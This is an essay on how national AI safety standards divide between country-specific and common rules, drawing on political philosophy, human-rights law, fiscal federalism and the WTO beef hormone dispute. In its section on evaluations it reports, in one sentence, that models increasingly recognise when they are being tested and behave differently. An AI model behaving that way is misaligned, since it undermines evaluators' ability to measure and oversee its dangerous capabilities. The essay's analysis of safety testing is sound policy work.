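# Which Parts of AI Safety Standards May Differ by Country and Which May Not

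## What an AI safety standard contains

An AI safety standard sets out what the makers of an AI system must do, or promise to do, to keep it from causing harm. Governments, standards committees and the companies themselves write these standards. Since 2024 the European Union, China, South Korea and several American states have adopted their own, which differ in the systems they cover, the harms they list and the reports they require. Some differences reflect a society's values, such as what a chatbot may tell a user about religion. Others determine whether anyone tests a dangerous model before its release or hears about an accident afterwards, and these affect people in countries that had no say in the rule.

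Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. One such model writes poems, repairs software and answers questions about virology, so it attracts two sorts of rule at once. A content rule governs what an AI system may or must say, show or refuse. A technical safety requirement obliges a developer to measure, limit, secure or report a model's dangerous capabilities or failures. Both go under the name of safety. Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for safety and security together. The English translation of China's national standard for generative AI, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), mostly renders it as "safety", although the Chinese authors' own English title has "security". (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

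### Four kinds of document

Statutes are legally binding. California, for example, enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The online archive AGORA reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act's heaviest requirements apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks or face civil penalties.

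A code of practice fills in the detail that a statute leaves open. The EU's AI Act puts four duties on providers of the most advanced models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the wording is broad and names no specific compliance measures. Independent experts supplied those measures in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool that creates no new obligations. But the Act is binding, and the Commission has enforced it with fines since 2 August 2026, so a company that declines to sign the code still has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

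Technical standards specify details such as sample sizes and pass marks. China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has a strong reason to meet it, because it was drafted to support the official filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion. However, a catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as "recommended", which suggests that compliance is voluntary. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete.

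The companies' own documents are called safety frameworks. In them, a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. Anthropic can also change the policy at will. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its online version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. California's SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days. It is less clear how far the law applies to Anthropic's policy, because the company addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

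Whether a standard is binding is often a matter of degree. A statute or a registration procedure can give legal effect to a voluntary standard, and even a binding statute can let companies decide what the specific requirements are.

### A rule about biological weapons

Hardly anyone would object to the rule "do not release a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon", but no engineer could apply it as it stands. Someone first has to settle five things: the harm to avoid, the risk to accept, the trigger that brings a model under the rule, the method of measurement, and the procedure (who reports what to whom, and when).

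Safety standards broadly agree on which harms to cover but differ in the details. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six bills from American states, and found that every state bill covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as does the EU code. California's legislators call a risk catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model must also provide "expert-level assistance", and information that is already public in similar form does not count. Samwald and colleagues consider whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly raises the impact they could achieve, without setting a casualty threshold. Earlier American bills used 100 people rather than 50, and no experiment could show that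 50 is the right number.

The word "serious" leaves open how much risk to accept. A rule against any help at all would cover even a textbook, so every society has to choose a level of protection. The EU code leaves most of this choice to the developer. Each signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have understated what the model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. In practice, the rule becomes "do not release the model until safeguards have brought the risk down to a level you can justify". California's statute requires the developer to describe its own thresholds and safeguards and then keep to them, but it contains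 no such bar on release.

It is odd to leave companies so much discretion here, since how much danger the public should tolerate is one of the most political questions in the rule, and companies answer most of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that no established mechanism exists for validating these decisions before a release, and that company frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A company's answer can also depend on its competitors. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

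The trigger usually works in two stages. Testing every model for weapons knowledge would be wasteful, so lawmakers first filter models roughly by the amount of computation used to train them. They measure this in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure is the total for training, not a rate per second. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU presumes that a model is highly capable above 10^25 FLOP, while California sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. Training computation is fairly easy to establish, but it doesn't measure what a model knows about biology.

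A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards are required. Anthropic sets one at the point where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Past that point, the company applies filters that screen for dangerous exchanges and security controls that include protection against theft of the model. A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapons. The concern there is that a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred.

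Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether it has crossed such a line. Samwald and colleagues list several methods. The simplest is a set of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous help out of the model, as an attacker would. A human uplift study compares how far people get on a task with and without the model, and it tests most directly what the rule is about. Testers must also try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Under the code, results should also be reproducible by other researchers and hold outside the test environment.

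Here the rule depends mostly on facts. Whether the model helps a novice does not vary by country, but it is hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and they caution that a red team's failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is small. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. How much doubt should be enough to hold a model back is again a question of values, even though this part of the rule looked purely technical.

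The last part of a standard is the procedure. In the EU, a signatory sends the authorities a Model Report before it places the model on the market, with its reasons for going ahead, its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. In California, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and reports serious accidents within a legal deadline. Anthropic publishes redacted Risk Reports and aims to have outside experts review them. Much of this is administrative convention, and two offices could sensibly choose different forms, but a regulator cannot check a company's judgement without receiving test results.

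### A rule about insults to religion

"Do not insult religion" has the same five parts, but different ones are difficult. The closest item in China's standard is "discrimination on the basis of beliefs", one of 31 risks in an appendix that also includes incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. The rules differ because a ban on discrimination protects believers, whereas a ban on insult may protect a doctrine, a prophet or public order. A society has to decide which of these it means to protect, and whether satire or a historian's doubts about a sacred text count as insults. These decisions define the harm, and better instruments will not make them easier.

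The Chinese standard sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk by requiring that at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample be free of all 31 risks. Testers choose questions that are likely to produce bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower. Allowing one bad answer in ten can make sense for rude remarks, but it would be absurd for workable instructions on growing a pathogen, because a single answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

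The standard applies when a company offers the service to the public. The model's capability hardly matters, since a weak chatbot can insult people just as a strong one can.

The standard measures discrimination largely by counting. For each type of discrimination, CSET's translation gives a minimum of 100 keywords for screening text and 50 test questions. Providers are to update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly, and the questions must cover every language the service supports. To prevent a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss religion at all, the standard also requires a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about beliefs. Meeting these requirements takes some technical skill, because a test in Mandarin may miss an insult in Uyghur, and a keyword list will flag a scholar quoting a slur. Someone must still judge whether a given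 answer is discriminatory, and the standard leaves the criteria to the provider.

The provider assesses its own service, and the authorities and outside testing institutions can use the same methods as a reference. Users must also have a channel for complaints. Complaints suit harms that the offended person notices at once, but they can't be relied on to reveal that a model has helped with a weapon.

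The weapons rule is mostly a matter of measurement, while the religion rule is mostly a choice of values. If laboratories in Jakarta and Paris examine the same model and disagree about whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, then one of them has made a mistake or they have run different tests, and more work could in principle settle the matter. On religion, they might agree about every word the model produced and still disagree about whether it had broken the rule. But the weapons rule also requires deciding how much risk to tolerate and how much useful medical research to give up for safety, a trade-off that the EU code's drafters acknowledge. The religion rule also involves measurement, since it needs a fair sample in every language.

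### Who writes and who measures

Five bodies recur in this field, and their work touches different components:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the Model Reports and can bring a model under the strictest duties even if it falls below the compute threshold.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
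- The UK AI Security Institute, which also had "Safety" in its name until 2025, is a government body that evaluates advanced models and develops methods for doing so.
- TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, is responsible for the generative AI standard. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek took part in the drafting alongside state institutes and universities.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes in nine countries and the EU. China is not a member.

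The network deals only with methods of measurement. Its first guidance, described in the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), explains how to choose tests, bring out a model's abilities and make results comparable, but does not tell governments how much risk to accept. National interests still enter the network's discussions. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in them as well as for good measurement science.

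CSIS found broad agreement among governments that developers must write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. Governments disagreed about which developers and models to cover and which harms to count, with the EU adding large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights to the American list. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in facing one set of rules instead of many, argues that countries should harmonise their governance, including the standards of evidence they demand, to avoid a race to the bottom. That argument is stronger for some components than for others. A country that picks its own definition of religious insult mainly affects its own users, while one that accepts a careless test of whether a model can help build weapons puts everyone the model can reach at risk. Whether a country may choose for itself therefore has to be decided separately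 for the harm, the accepted risk, the trigger, the method and the procedure.

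## When a country may set its own rule

Political philosophers, lawyers and economists were arguing about which rules a nation may set for itself long before anyone regulated AI. Those who favor local choice cite differences in values, local knowledge, and the chance for governments to learn from one another's experiments. Each argument has limits, some of which the same writers identified.

### Why rules may differ

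*Thick and Thin*, by the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1994), begins with a television clip from 1989 of people marching through Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew little about Czech culture, but he understood the signs at once and could have carried one himself. The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying to them, the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, and the party elite to lose its privileges. He calls what he shared with them thin morality. Thick morality is the fuller meaning that a society gives to the same words, which outsiders may well miss if they don't know its history and institutions. When the Czechs turned to designing a health care system, they would want one that suited them and would not insist that other nations copy it.

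Walzer thinks people have a thick morality from the start, and the thin part that societies share becomes visible only on special occasions, such as a confrontation with a tyrant. He therefore rejects the idea that thin morality is a foundation on which each society builds. Nobody can write the shared part down in neutral words, because any list of universal principles will use the idiom of some particular culture. Walzer doesn't consider the thin part trivial, since it contains the demands people insist on most passionately.

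*Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, objects that thin morality is less universal than this suggests, since many cultures permit slavery, the abuse of conquered enemies or deep divisions of caste. The reviewer would base it instead on the inviolability of each human being. The objection looks historically right, so somebody has to argue for a universal minimum and cannot simply observe one. But a minimum for AI safety can be quite modest, and governments that disagree about caste or apostasy can still agree that nobody should help a stranger make a pathogen.

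The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the American philosopher's explanation for why such disagreements last, even among decent people. Rawls thought questions of religion, philosophy and morality are so hard that conscientious people with different upbringings and experiences answer them differently. He called this the burdens of judgment. Citizens who accept it will not use the state to impose their own worldview on others who also want fair terms. If all the worldviews in a society support that kind of toleration, the society has what Rawls called reasonable pluralism.

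Rawls (1993), in *The Law of Peoples*, extended the argument to relations between countries. He argued that a liberal society would break its own principle of toleration if it demanded liberal institutions everywhere. It should therefore respect any society that is peaceful and not expansionist, has a legal system its people regard as legitimate, and honours basic human rights. These conditions exclude tyrannies but can be met by a religious state without a liberal constitution.

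The argument from pluralism does not fully carry over from persons to countries, because every country contains the same variety of worldviews that the argument started from. When a ministry decides what a chatbot may tell users about religion, it decides for atheists and minority faiths as well. In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer (1989) accepts that the case for autonomy holds for individuals as well as for peoples. Pluralism therefore gives a government a claim against foreign interference, but that claim weakens as the government leaves its own citizens less room to differ.

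It is also hard to tell whether a national rule expresses national values. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, compares six jurisdictions and attributes a distinct philosophy to each, such as the protection of rights in the EU, market leadership in the United States, social stability in China, and sovereignty and development in South Africa. He infers these philosophies largely from laws and strategies, which are much better evidence of what governments profess than of what citizens believe. His account of the United States runs from an executive order on safety testing in 2023 to a turn towards deregulation in 2025. That turn followed a change of president, and the nation's values can hardly have changed that much in two years.

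Another argument for local choice is that local regulators can be more competent. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a higher authority steps in only where a lower one cannot do the job adequately. A regulator in Nairobi will usually recognise an ethnic insult in Swahili sooner than one in Geneva, even if both agree on whether such insults are wrong. In biology, the same principle can favour pooling the work, because the facts about a virus are the same everywhere and few countries have enough specialists to test a model for dangerous knowledge of it.

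Variety is also useful when nobody knows which rule works best. Under what Oates calls "laboratory federalism" in his survey *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, several governments trying different rules should learn more than one government trying a single rule. For instance, it is unclear whether developers take more care when they must publish their risk assessments or when they must send them to a regulator. California relies more on published summaries and the EU on reports to the authorities, so researchers may be able to compare the results in a few years. They will need a common measure of success. The country that runs an experiment should bear most of the harm if it fails, so a lenient rule on dangerous models is a poor experiment because its failure would also harm people in other countries.

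### A schoolbook that England banned

In the case of Richard Handyside, a London publisher, European judges had to decide how far national values can justify a restriction. In 1971 Handyside prepared an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which two Danes had written for schoolchildren, and 26 of its 208 pages dealt with sex. Police seized about 1,200 of the 20,000 copies printed. A court fined Handyside £50 for possessing obscene books for gain and ordered the seized copies destroyed. But the book circulated freely in most member states of the Council of Europe, and in Scotland a magistrate acquitted a Glasgow bookseller charged over it.

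Handyside complained that the English authorities had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention lets a state restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as the protection of morals, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which was the main point in dispute. In the *Handyside case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights found no uniform European conception of morals. It held that national authorities, through "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were better placed than an international court to judge what morals required. It described the Convention's machinery as subsidiary to national systems, which is the principle of subsidiarity in legal form. A state therefore has a margin of appreciation, meaning some latitude in deciding whether a restriction is necessary. England was not shown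 to be wrong just because other countries were more tolerant, since each country had considered the views prevailing on its own territory.

This latitude has limits. The European Court of Human Rights kept the final say over a measure's aim and necessity, and it required any restriction to be proportionate. It also held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". The Court still found no violation, giving particular weight to the book's young readership and noting that the authorities had not acted against a revised edition, which suggested restraint.

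Deference was fairly easy here. The feared harm fell on English children, and no foreign government had much reason to mind. The dispute was also largely about values. The English appeal court had heard seven expert witnesses for the prosecution and nine for the defence, and it concluded that with children from such varied backgrounds it was difficult to speak of "true facts". The word "corrupt" contains a view of how a child ought to turn out, so whether a book corrupts a child is not purely an empirical question. If the experts had been arguing about whether a reactor leaked, the judges would have had much less reason to defer to national opinion.

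Under the doctrine, judges can mistake a passing majority for a national conviction. *The Little Red Schoolbook*, an account of the case on the human-rights website EachOther, notes that the uncensored text finally came out in Britain in 2014. The doctrine also depends on trust in national institutions. The judges in Strasbourg were reviewing a decision that an independent court had made after a public argument in a free press. If a government controls both the courts and the newspapers, outsiders have little way of checking its account of what the nation believes.

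### When a state may restrict speech

The UN experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty open to countries worldwide, take a stricter line. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. Its third paragraph, Article 19(3), lets states restrict that freedom under conditions that the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains:

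1. The restriction must have a basis in law. The law must be public, and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It may not give officials unfettered discretion.
2. It must serve one of the listed aims, which are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. No other aim counts.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. It has to be capable of achieving its purpose, intrude less than any other measure that would work, and be in proportion to the interest it protects. The state must also show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

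Two complaints against Canada illustrate the test of necessity. In the first, the authorities had banned commercial advertising in one language to protect another. Such a ban fails the test if the state could have protected the language without restricting speech. The second complaint came from a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community. The authorities had moved the teacher to a job outside the classroom, and the UN Human Rights Committee accepted the transfer as necessary to protect children of that faith in the school district.

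The UN Human Rights Committee expressly rejects the margin of appreciation. A state has to identify the precise threat, and the Committee judges for itself whether that threat made the restriction necessary. When a state restricts speech to protect morals, it may not rely on principles from only one tradition. Handyside might well have won under this test, because the English courts found that the book tended to corrupt young readers but did not trace any specific harm to it.

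A country generally may not forbid chatbots to insult religion. The UN Human Rights Committee considers blasphemy bans incompatible with the Covenant, except where they target advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Even then, a ban may not favour one religion over another or prevent criticism of religious leaders and doctrines. A state may therefore forbid a chatbot to incite violence against Copts, but not to criticise a prophet. A state also may not block a website solely because it criticises the government. It seems reasonable to extend this protection to chatbots, because their users are seeking and receiving information, whether or not a chatbot's output counts as speech.

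A rule against help with biological weapons also restricts information, but it is much easier to justify. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen serves public health and national security, is directly connected to the harm it aims to prevent, and can leave most information about biology available. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would still be disproportionate.

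The Covenant binds only the states that have joined it, and the experts cannot enforce their views, which many governments ignore. The test is still useful for judging whether a restriction is legitimate, because a government that applies it has to name a threat and explain why a milder measure would not be enough, rather than simply say that its culture is different.

### Universal norms and powerful states

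Talk of universal norms has a bad history, and many people outside Europe and North America are suspicious of it. Walzer describes one kind of universalism that starts from one God and one law for all humanity, and he connects it with the missions and empires of nations that called themselves Christian. People who believe they already have the law that everyone else will one day adopt tend to see other nations' histories as records of ignorance. According to Catherine Audard, the relativists John Gray and Barry Hindess consider Rawls's law of peoples dangerously universalistic, because it extends a liberal conception of justice to cultures that may not accept it. Other critics think Rawls tolerates too many violations of rights.

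The suspicion has a concrete basis in AI, because a few countries have most of the leading laboratories and specialists, and the American member of the international measurement network has promised to advocate for US interests there. Wa Nkongolo presents South Africa's emphasis on digital sovereignty as an alternative to copying European or American rules.

Rawls answered the charge of Western bias by arguing that liberal and hierarchical societies would agree on the same law of peoples, so its content does not depend on anything peculiar to the West. But he works out the principles among liberal societies first and adds hierarchical ones afterwards, which is close to what his critics complain about. Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, reconstructs the theory so that decent non-liberal peoples help settle what human rights are. This improves the argument, but it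 is still a thought experiment and no substitute for including those peoples in the actual decisions.

Walzer prefers another kind of universalism, which he finds in the prophet Amos. In Amos, God reminds the Israelites that he also led the Philistines and the Syrians out of other lands. Each people has its own liberation, and none has to repeat Israel's history or adopt its laws. Countries could similarly reach a common minimum for AI without agreeing on a philosophy, with one starting from individual rights and another from social stability.

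Another problem with the objection is that countries with little influence over AI standards suffer when there are no common norms. They host few of the developers, so they are exposed to risks that they cannot regulate at the source. Without a common floor (a minimum that every country applies and any country may exceed), the preferences of powerful states determine how much risk everyone else bears. Unequal drafting is a good reason to ask who had a vote and who pays for compliance, but not to do without the norm.

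### The decentralisation theorem

Economists have a way of weighing local preferences against harm to neighbours. In 1972 Wallace Oates published what he called the decentralisation theorem, which concerns public goods such as street lighting. If the benefits of a good stay within one district, and it costs the same whether the local or the central government provides it, then letting each local government choose the best level for its own residents is always at least as efficient as providing one level everywhere. This is because a local government can choose the uniform level where it suits the district, but can also choose a different level that suits the district better. *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities* quotes the theorem as the starting point of the economic literature on this question.

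The argument fails when benefits or harms cross borders, because a local government has no reason to count effects on its neighbours. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes a trade-off in which central provision is wastefully uniform and local provision neglects spillovers (the harm or benefit that one place's choice causes in another). According to *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities*, later economists favour central decisions where spillovers are widespread.

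In a hypothetical example, country A prefers a safety rule of strictness 2, and country B prefers 8. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between its rule and its preference, so a rule one step off gives a loss of 1 and a rule three steps off gives a loss of 9. If A's rule is *a*, B's rule is *b*, and there are no spillovers, the total loss is (*a* − 2)² + (*b* − 8)². Separate rules of 2 and 8 give no loss. A uniform rule of 5 gives each country a loss of 9, or 18 in total, with no benefit to offset it.

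Now suppose A's leniency harms people in B, causing 8 points of harm for each step A's rule is below 8. This adds 8 × (8 − *a*) to the total. Under a floor of 6, A moves up to 6 and B stays at 8.

| Arrangement | A's rule | B's rule | Cost to A | Cost to B of its own rule | Spillover onto B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Uniform rule of 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 24 | 42 |
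| Uniform rule of 8 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Floor of 6 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 32 |

Of the four options, the floor is now the best and separate rules are the worst. The best level for the floor is 6, because raising A's rule from 5 to 6 adds 7 points to A's loss and takes 8 off B's, while raising it again to 7 would add 9 to A's and take only 8 off B's. Even the best uniform rule, 7, does worse than the floor, with a total loss of 34, because it is slightly too strict for A and holds B below the level B wants.

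The result depends on the size of the spillover. If B lost only 4 points per step, separate rules would produce a total loss of 24, less than under any uniform rule, but a floor of 4 would reduce the loss to 20. If B lost 12 points or more per step, the best floor would be 8, and A would have to adopt B's rule. The floor's advantage over the best uniform rule shrinks as the spillover grows, from 8 points when B loses 4 per step to 2 points when B loses 8 and zero when B loses 12 or more.

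Adding the two countries' losses together assumes that a point of welfare means the same in A and B and counts equally in both. Many philosophers and economists doubt that anyone can make such comparisons, and the best floor depends on them. It would fall to 4 if A's points counted double and rise to 8 if B's did. The total also hides how each country fares. Moving from separate rules to a floor of 6 leaves A 16 points worse off and B 32 points better off, so A has no selfish reason to agree unless B offers something in return. B could compensate A in full and still come out 16 points ahead. In practice nobody knows the preferences or the spillover this precisely, and B may have ways of protecting itself at home that the example leaves out.

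*Tobin Meets Oates* supports floors for somewhat different reasons. It analyses public services when people care about the level that residents of other districts receive. For a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient system was a common minimum that local governments could exceed at their own expense. Public services differ from safety rules in many ways, but in both cases a floor raises the lowest levels without preventing anyone from going higher. Oates's theorem compares local choice only with a single uniform level, so it is not a reason to prefer separate rules to a floor.

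### Four tests

The arguments so far suggest four questions about any part of a safety standard.

1. **Does the harm stay inside the country?** If it does, the decentralisation theorem favours separate rules. If it crosses the border, the example favours a common floor whose height depends on the spillover. Much turns on what counts as harm. Citizens of B may hate the thought that A permits blasphemy, and an economist who counted every preference would call this a spillover. Hardly any rule would then remain a country's own business. Walzer rules out forcible interference unless a people's choices injure or threaten the lives and liberties of innocent people, and that is a better boundary for this test. It excludes mere disapproval and includes a serious risk of harm that has not yet happened.

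2. **Is the disagreement about values or about facts?** The burdens of judgment are a reason to tolerate different values. They are no reason to keep two incompatible answers to the question of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. A useful check is whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same test results. If not, they need better shared evidence before they need a shared rule. Bengio and colleagues work on this basis. Their advisory panel includes nominees from China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the EU, and their report assesses the evidence without recommending policies. As with the weapons rule, a threshold that looks technical may still contain a value judgement.

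3. **Does difference defeat the rule's purpose?** Some rules work only if everyone follows the same one, even when it hardly matters which. Either side of the road will do, provided that all the drivers on it agree. Likewise, regulators who define accidents differently cannot combine their reports to spot a pattern. Difference can also defeat a rule by giving people a way round it, for example if they can download a dangerous model from the country with the weakest safeguards, or if governments relax their rules to attract developers.

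4. **Does the rule respect basic rights?** A content rule should satisfy the conditions of Article 19(3), and this holds even if its effects are entirely domestic, because the people it harms may be the country's own citizens. The test also limits how a country may exceed a common floor. Tighter laboratory security raises few problems, but a ban on criticising the government's safety record does, whatever protection the government says it provides.

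The four tests should not be scored by adding up passes and failures, because failing each one has a different consequence. A rule that violates basic rights is unjustified even if it passes the other three tests. If harm reaches other countries, a common minimum is needed, but countries may still differ above it. If countries dispute the facts, they need common methods of measurement, and each can then decide how to act on the results, as long as the harm stays within its borders. If differences between countries would defeat a rule's purpose, a shared definition or a compatible form may be enough to fix the problem.

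The harm covered by the weapons rule, for example, crosses borders, and how to measure it is largely a matter of fact, so there is a strong case for common requirements on both. Each country can still choose which office receives the test results. Canada could send them to a health ministry and Japan to an industry ministry, as long as a warning from one reaches the other in time.

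## How food safety and aviation rules divide national from common requirements

International rules for food and aviation have separated national from common requirements for decades. World trade law lets each country decide how much risk from food to accept, but a country that blocks food imports needs evidence of the risk. In aviation, countries share minimum standards, tell one another where their own rules differ, and can turn away airlines from a country that supervises its airlines badly. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed a similar system for AI.

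### Hormones in beef

American farmers have given cattle growth hormones since the 1950s, because treated animals gain more weight on less feed. According to Johnson's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014), a report for the US Congress, about two-thirds of American cattle receive them. Europeans turned against the practice in the 1970s, after reports that French veal producers were illegally using the synthetic hormone DES. Consumers suspected the hormones were linked to hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents.

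The European Community, which later became the EU, began restricting hormones in 1981. From 1 January 1989 it fully enforced a ban on meat from cattle given any of six hormones to promote growth, three natural and three synthetic. The ban covered both European and foreign meat, but it cost American exporters an estimated $100 million a year. The United States responded with 100 percent tariffs on $93 million worth of European goods.

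Many Americans thought Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef was disguised protectionism. Europe had large and expensive beef surpluses in the 1980s, and its cattle farmers feared cheaper imports. European consumers were also worried, and mad cow disease, though unrelated to hormones, worried them more in the 1990s. Because the ban served both farmers and consumers, it is hard to say which group it was meant for.

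The United States and Canada got a better legal argument in 1995, when the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* came into force. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants. Both countries brought complaints in 1996 and won before a WTO panel in August 1997. The EU appealed. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning but agreed that the ban was unlawful, because the EU had no risk assessment to support it.

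The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply but kept the ban. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of trade a year, a little over half of what it had asked for, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States put 100 percent duties on Roquefort, truffles, Dijon mustard and other foods, but spared British goods because Britain favoured lifting the ban. Much of the cost fell on people outside the beef trade. Gilda Industries, an importer of Spanish toasted bread, sued to get its product off the list.

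Meanwhile the EU commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it concluded that one of the hormones, estradiol, causes cancer, and that nobody knew enough to estimate the risk from the other five. It banned estradiol permanently and the others provisionally. The Americans replied that none of this evidence was new. After more litigation, the Appellate Body decided in October 2008 that the EU could keep its ban and the United States and Canada could keep their sanctions.

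The two sides settled in 2009 without agreeing on the science. The EU opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, initially 20,000 tonnes a year and later more than double that, and the United States dropped its extra duties in 2011. Other countries could use the quota too, so a further deal gave American ranchers a quota of their own, rising to 35,000 tonnes over seven years, according to the US trade office (USTR) in *United States and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the beef must still be hormone-free. The EU still enforces the ban. EuroMeatNews' *EU detects Brazilian beef containing hormones* (2026) reports that European auditors found in October 2025 that Brazil could not fully guarantee that its exports excluded estradiol-treated beef.

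### The level of protection and the evidence of risk

The Appellate Body held that a country has an autonomous right to choose its own level of protection, but that any measure it adopts to achieve that level must be based on an assessment of the risk. A country may therefore decide that even one extra cancer per million people is too many, but it needs some evidence that the meat could cause cancer.

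International standards have a limited role in this. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run, recommends food standards and had adopted some for five of the six hormones. Under the WTO agreement, a country's rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. The country may also adopt only parts of the standard, or aim for a higher level of protection if it justifies its rule with a risk assessment. The panel had read the agreement as requiring countries to conform to Codex standards. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that reading would have turned recommendations into binding law without the governments' consent.

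The judges were fairly generous about what counts as a risk assessment. It does not have to show a risk of any minimum size or reflect the majority view among scientists, and a country may use another government's assessment. The measure only has to have a "rational relationship" to the assessment. The EU still failed this test. Its cancer studies dealt with the hormones in general and did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. One expert put the added risk at between zero and one in a million, but had not studied those residues either. The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The judges accepted this as a relevant risk, but the EU had not assessed it.

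The WTO's appeal judges rejected the panel's distinction between scientific risk assessment and political risk management because the treaty does not contain it, so the ruling cannot be summed up as "science is common, values are national". The judges wanted an assessment to cover the danger "in human societies as they actually exist", including how hard it is to police farmers. The danger from an AI model also depends partly on who attacks its safeguards and how competently the developer maintains them, so an assessment that covered only laboratory tests would leave out much of the risk.

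One of the six hormones, melengestrol acetate, exposed a weakness in the rule. The United States and Canada had approved it but refused to share their safety studies, which they called confidential and proprietary. The panel therefore had almost no evidence about it, and the EU lost on this hormone too because it lacked a risk assessment. If only the cautious side has to produce evidence, the other side can gain by withholding its own. The problem would be worse in AI, because the developer holds both the model and most of the test results. A government that must justify stricter rules with evidence needs a right to obtain it.

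Article 5.7 of the agreement lets a country act provisionally on the information it has when the science is insufficient, but the country must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Instead of relying on this article in the first case, the EU argued that precaution was a general principle of international law, which would have justified a ban with no time limit. The judges declined to decide whether such a principle exists, but held that even if it did, it could not override the duty to assess the risk. They added that panels should remember that responsible governments tend to be cautious about irreversible harm.

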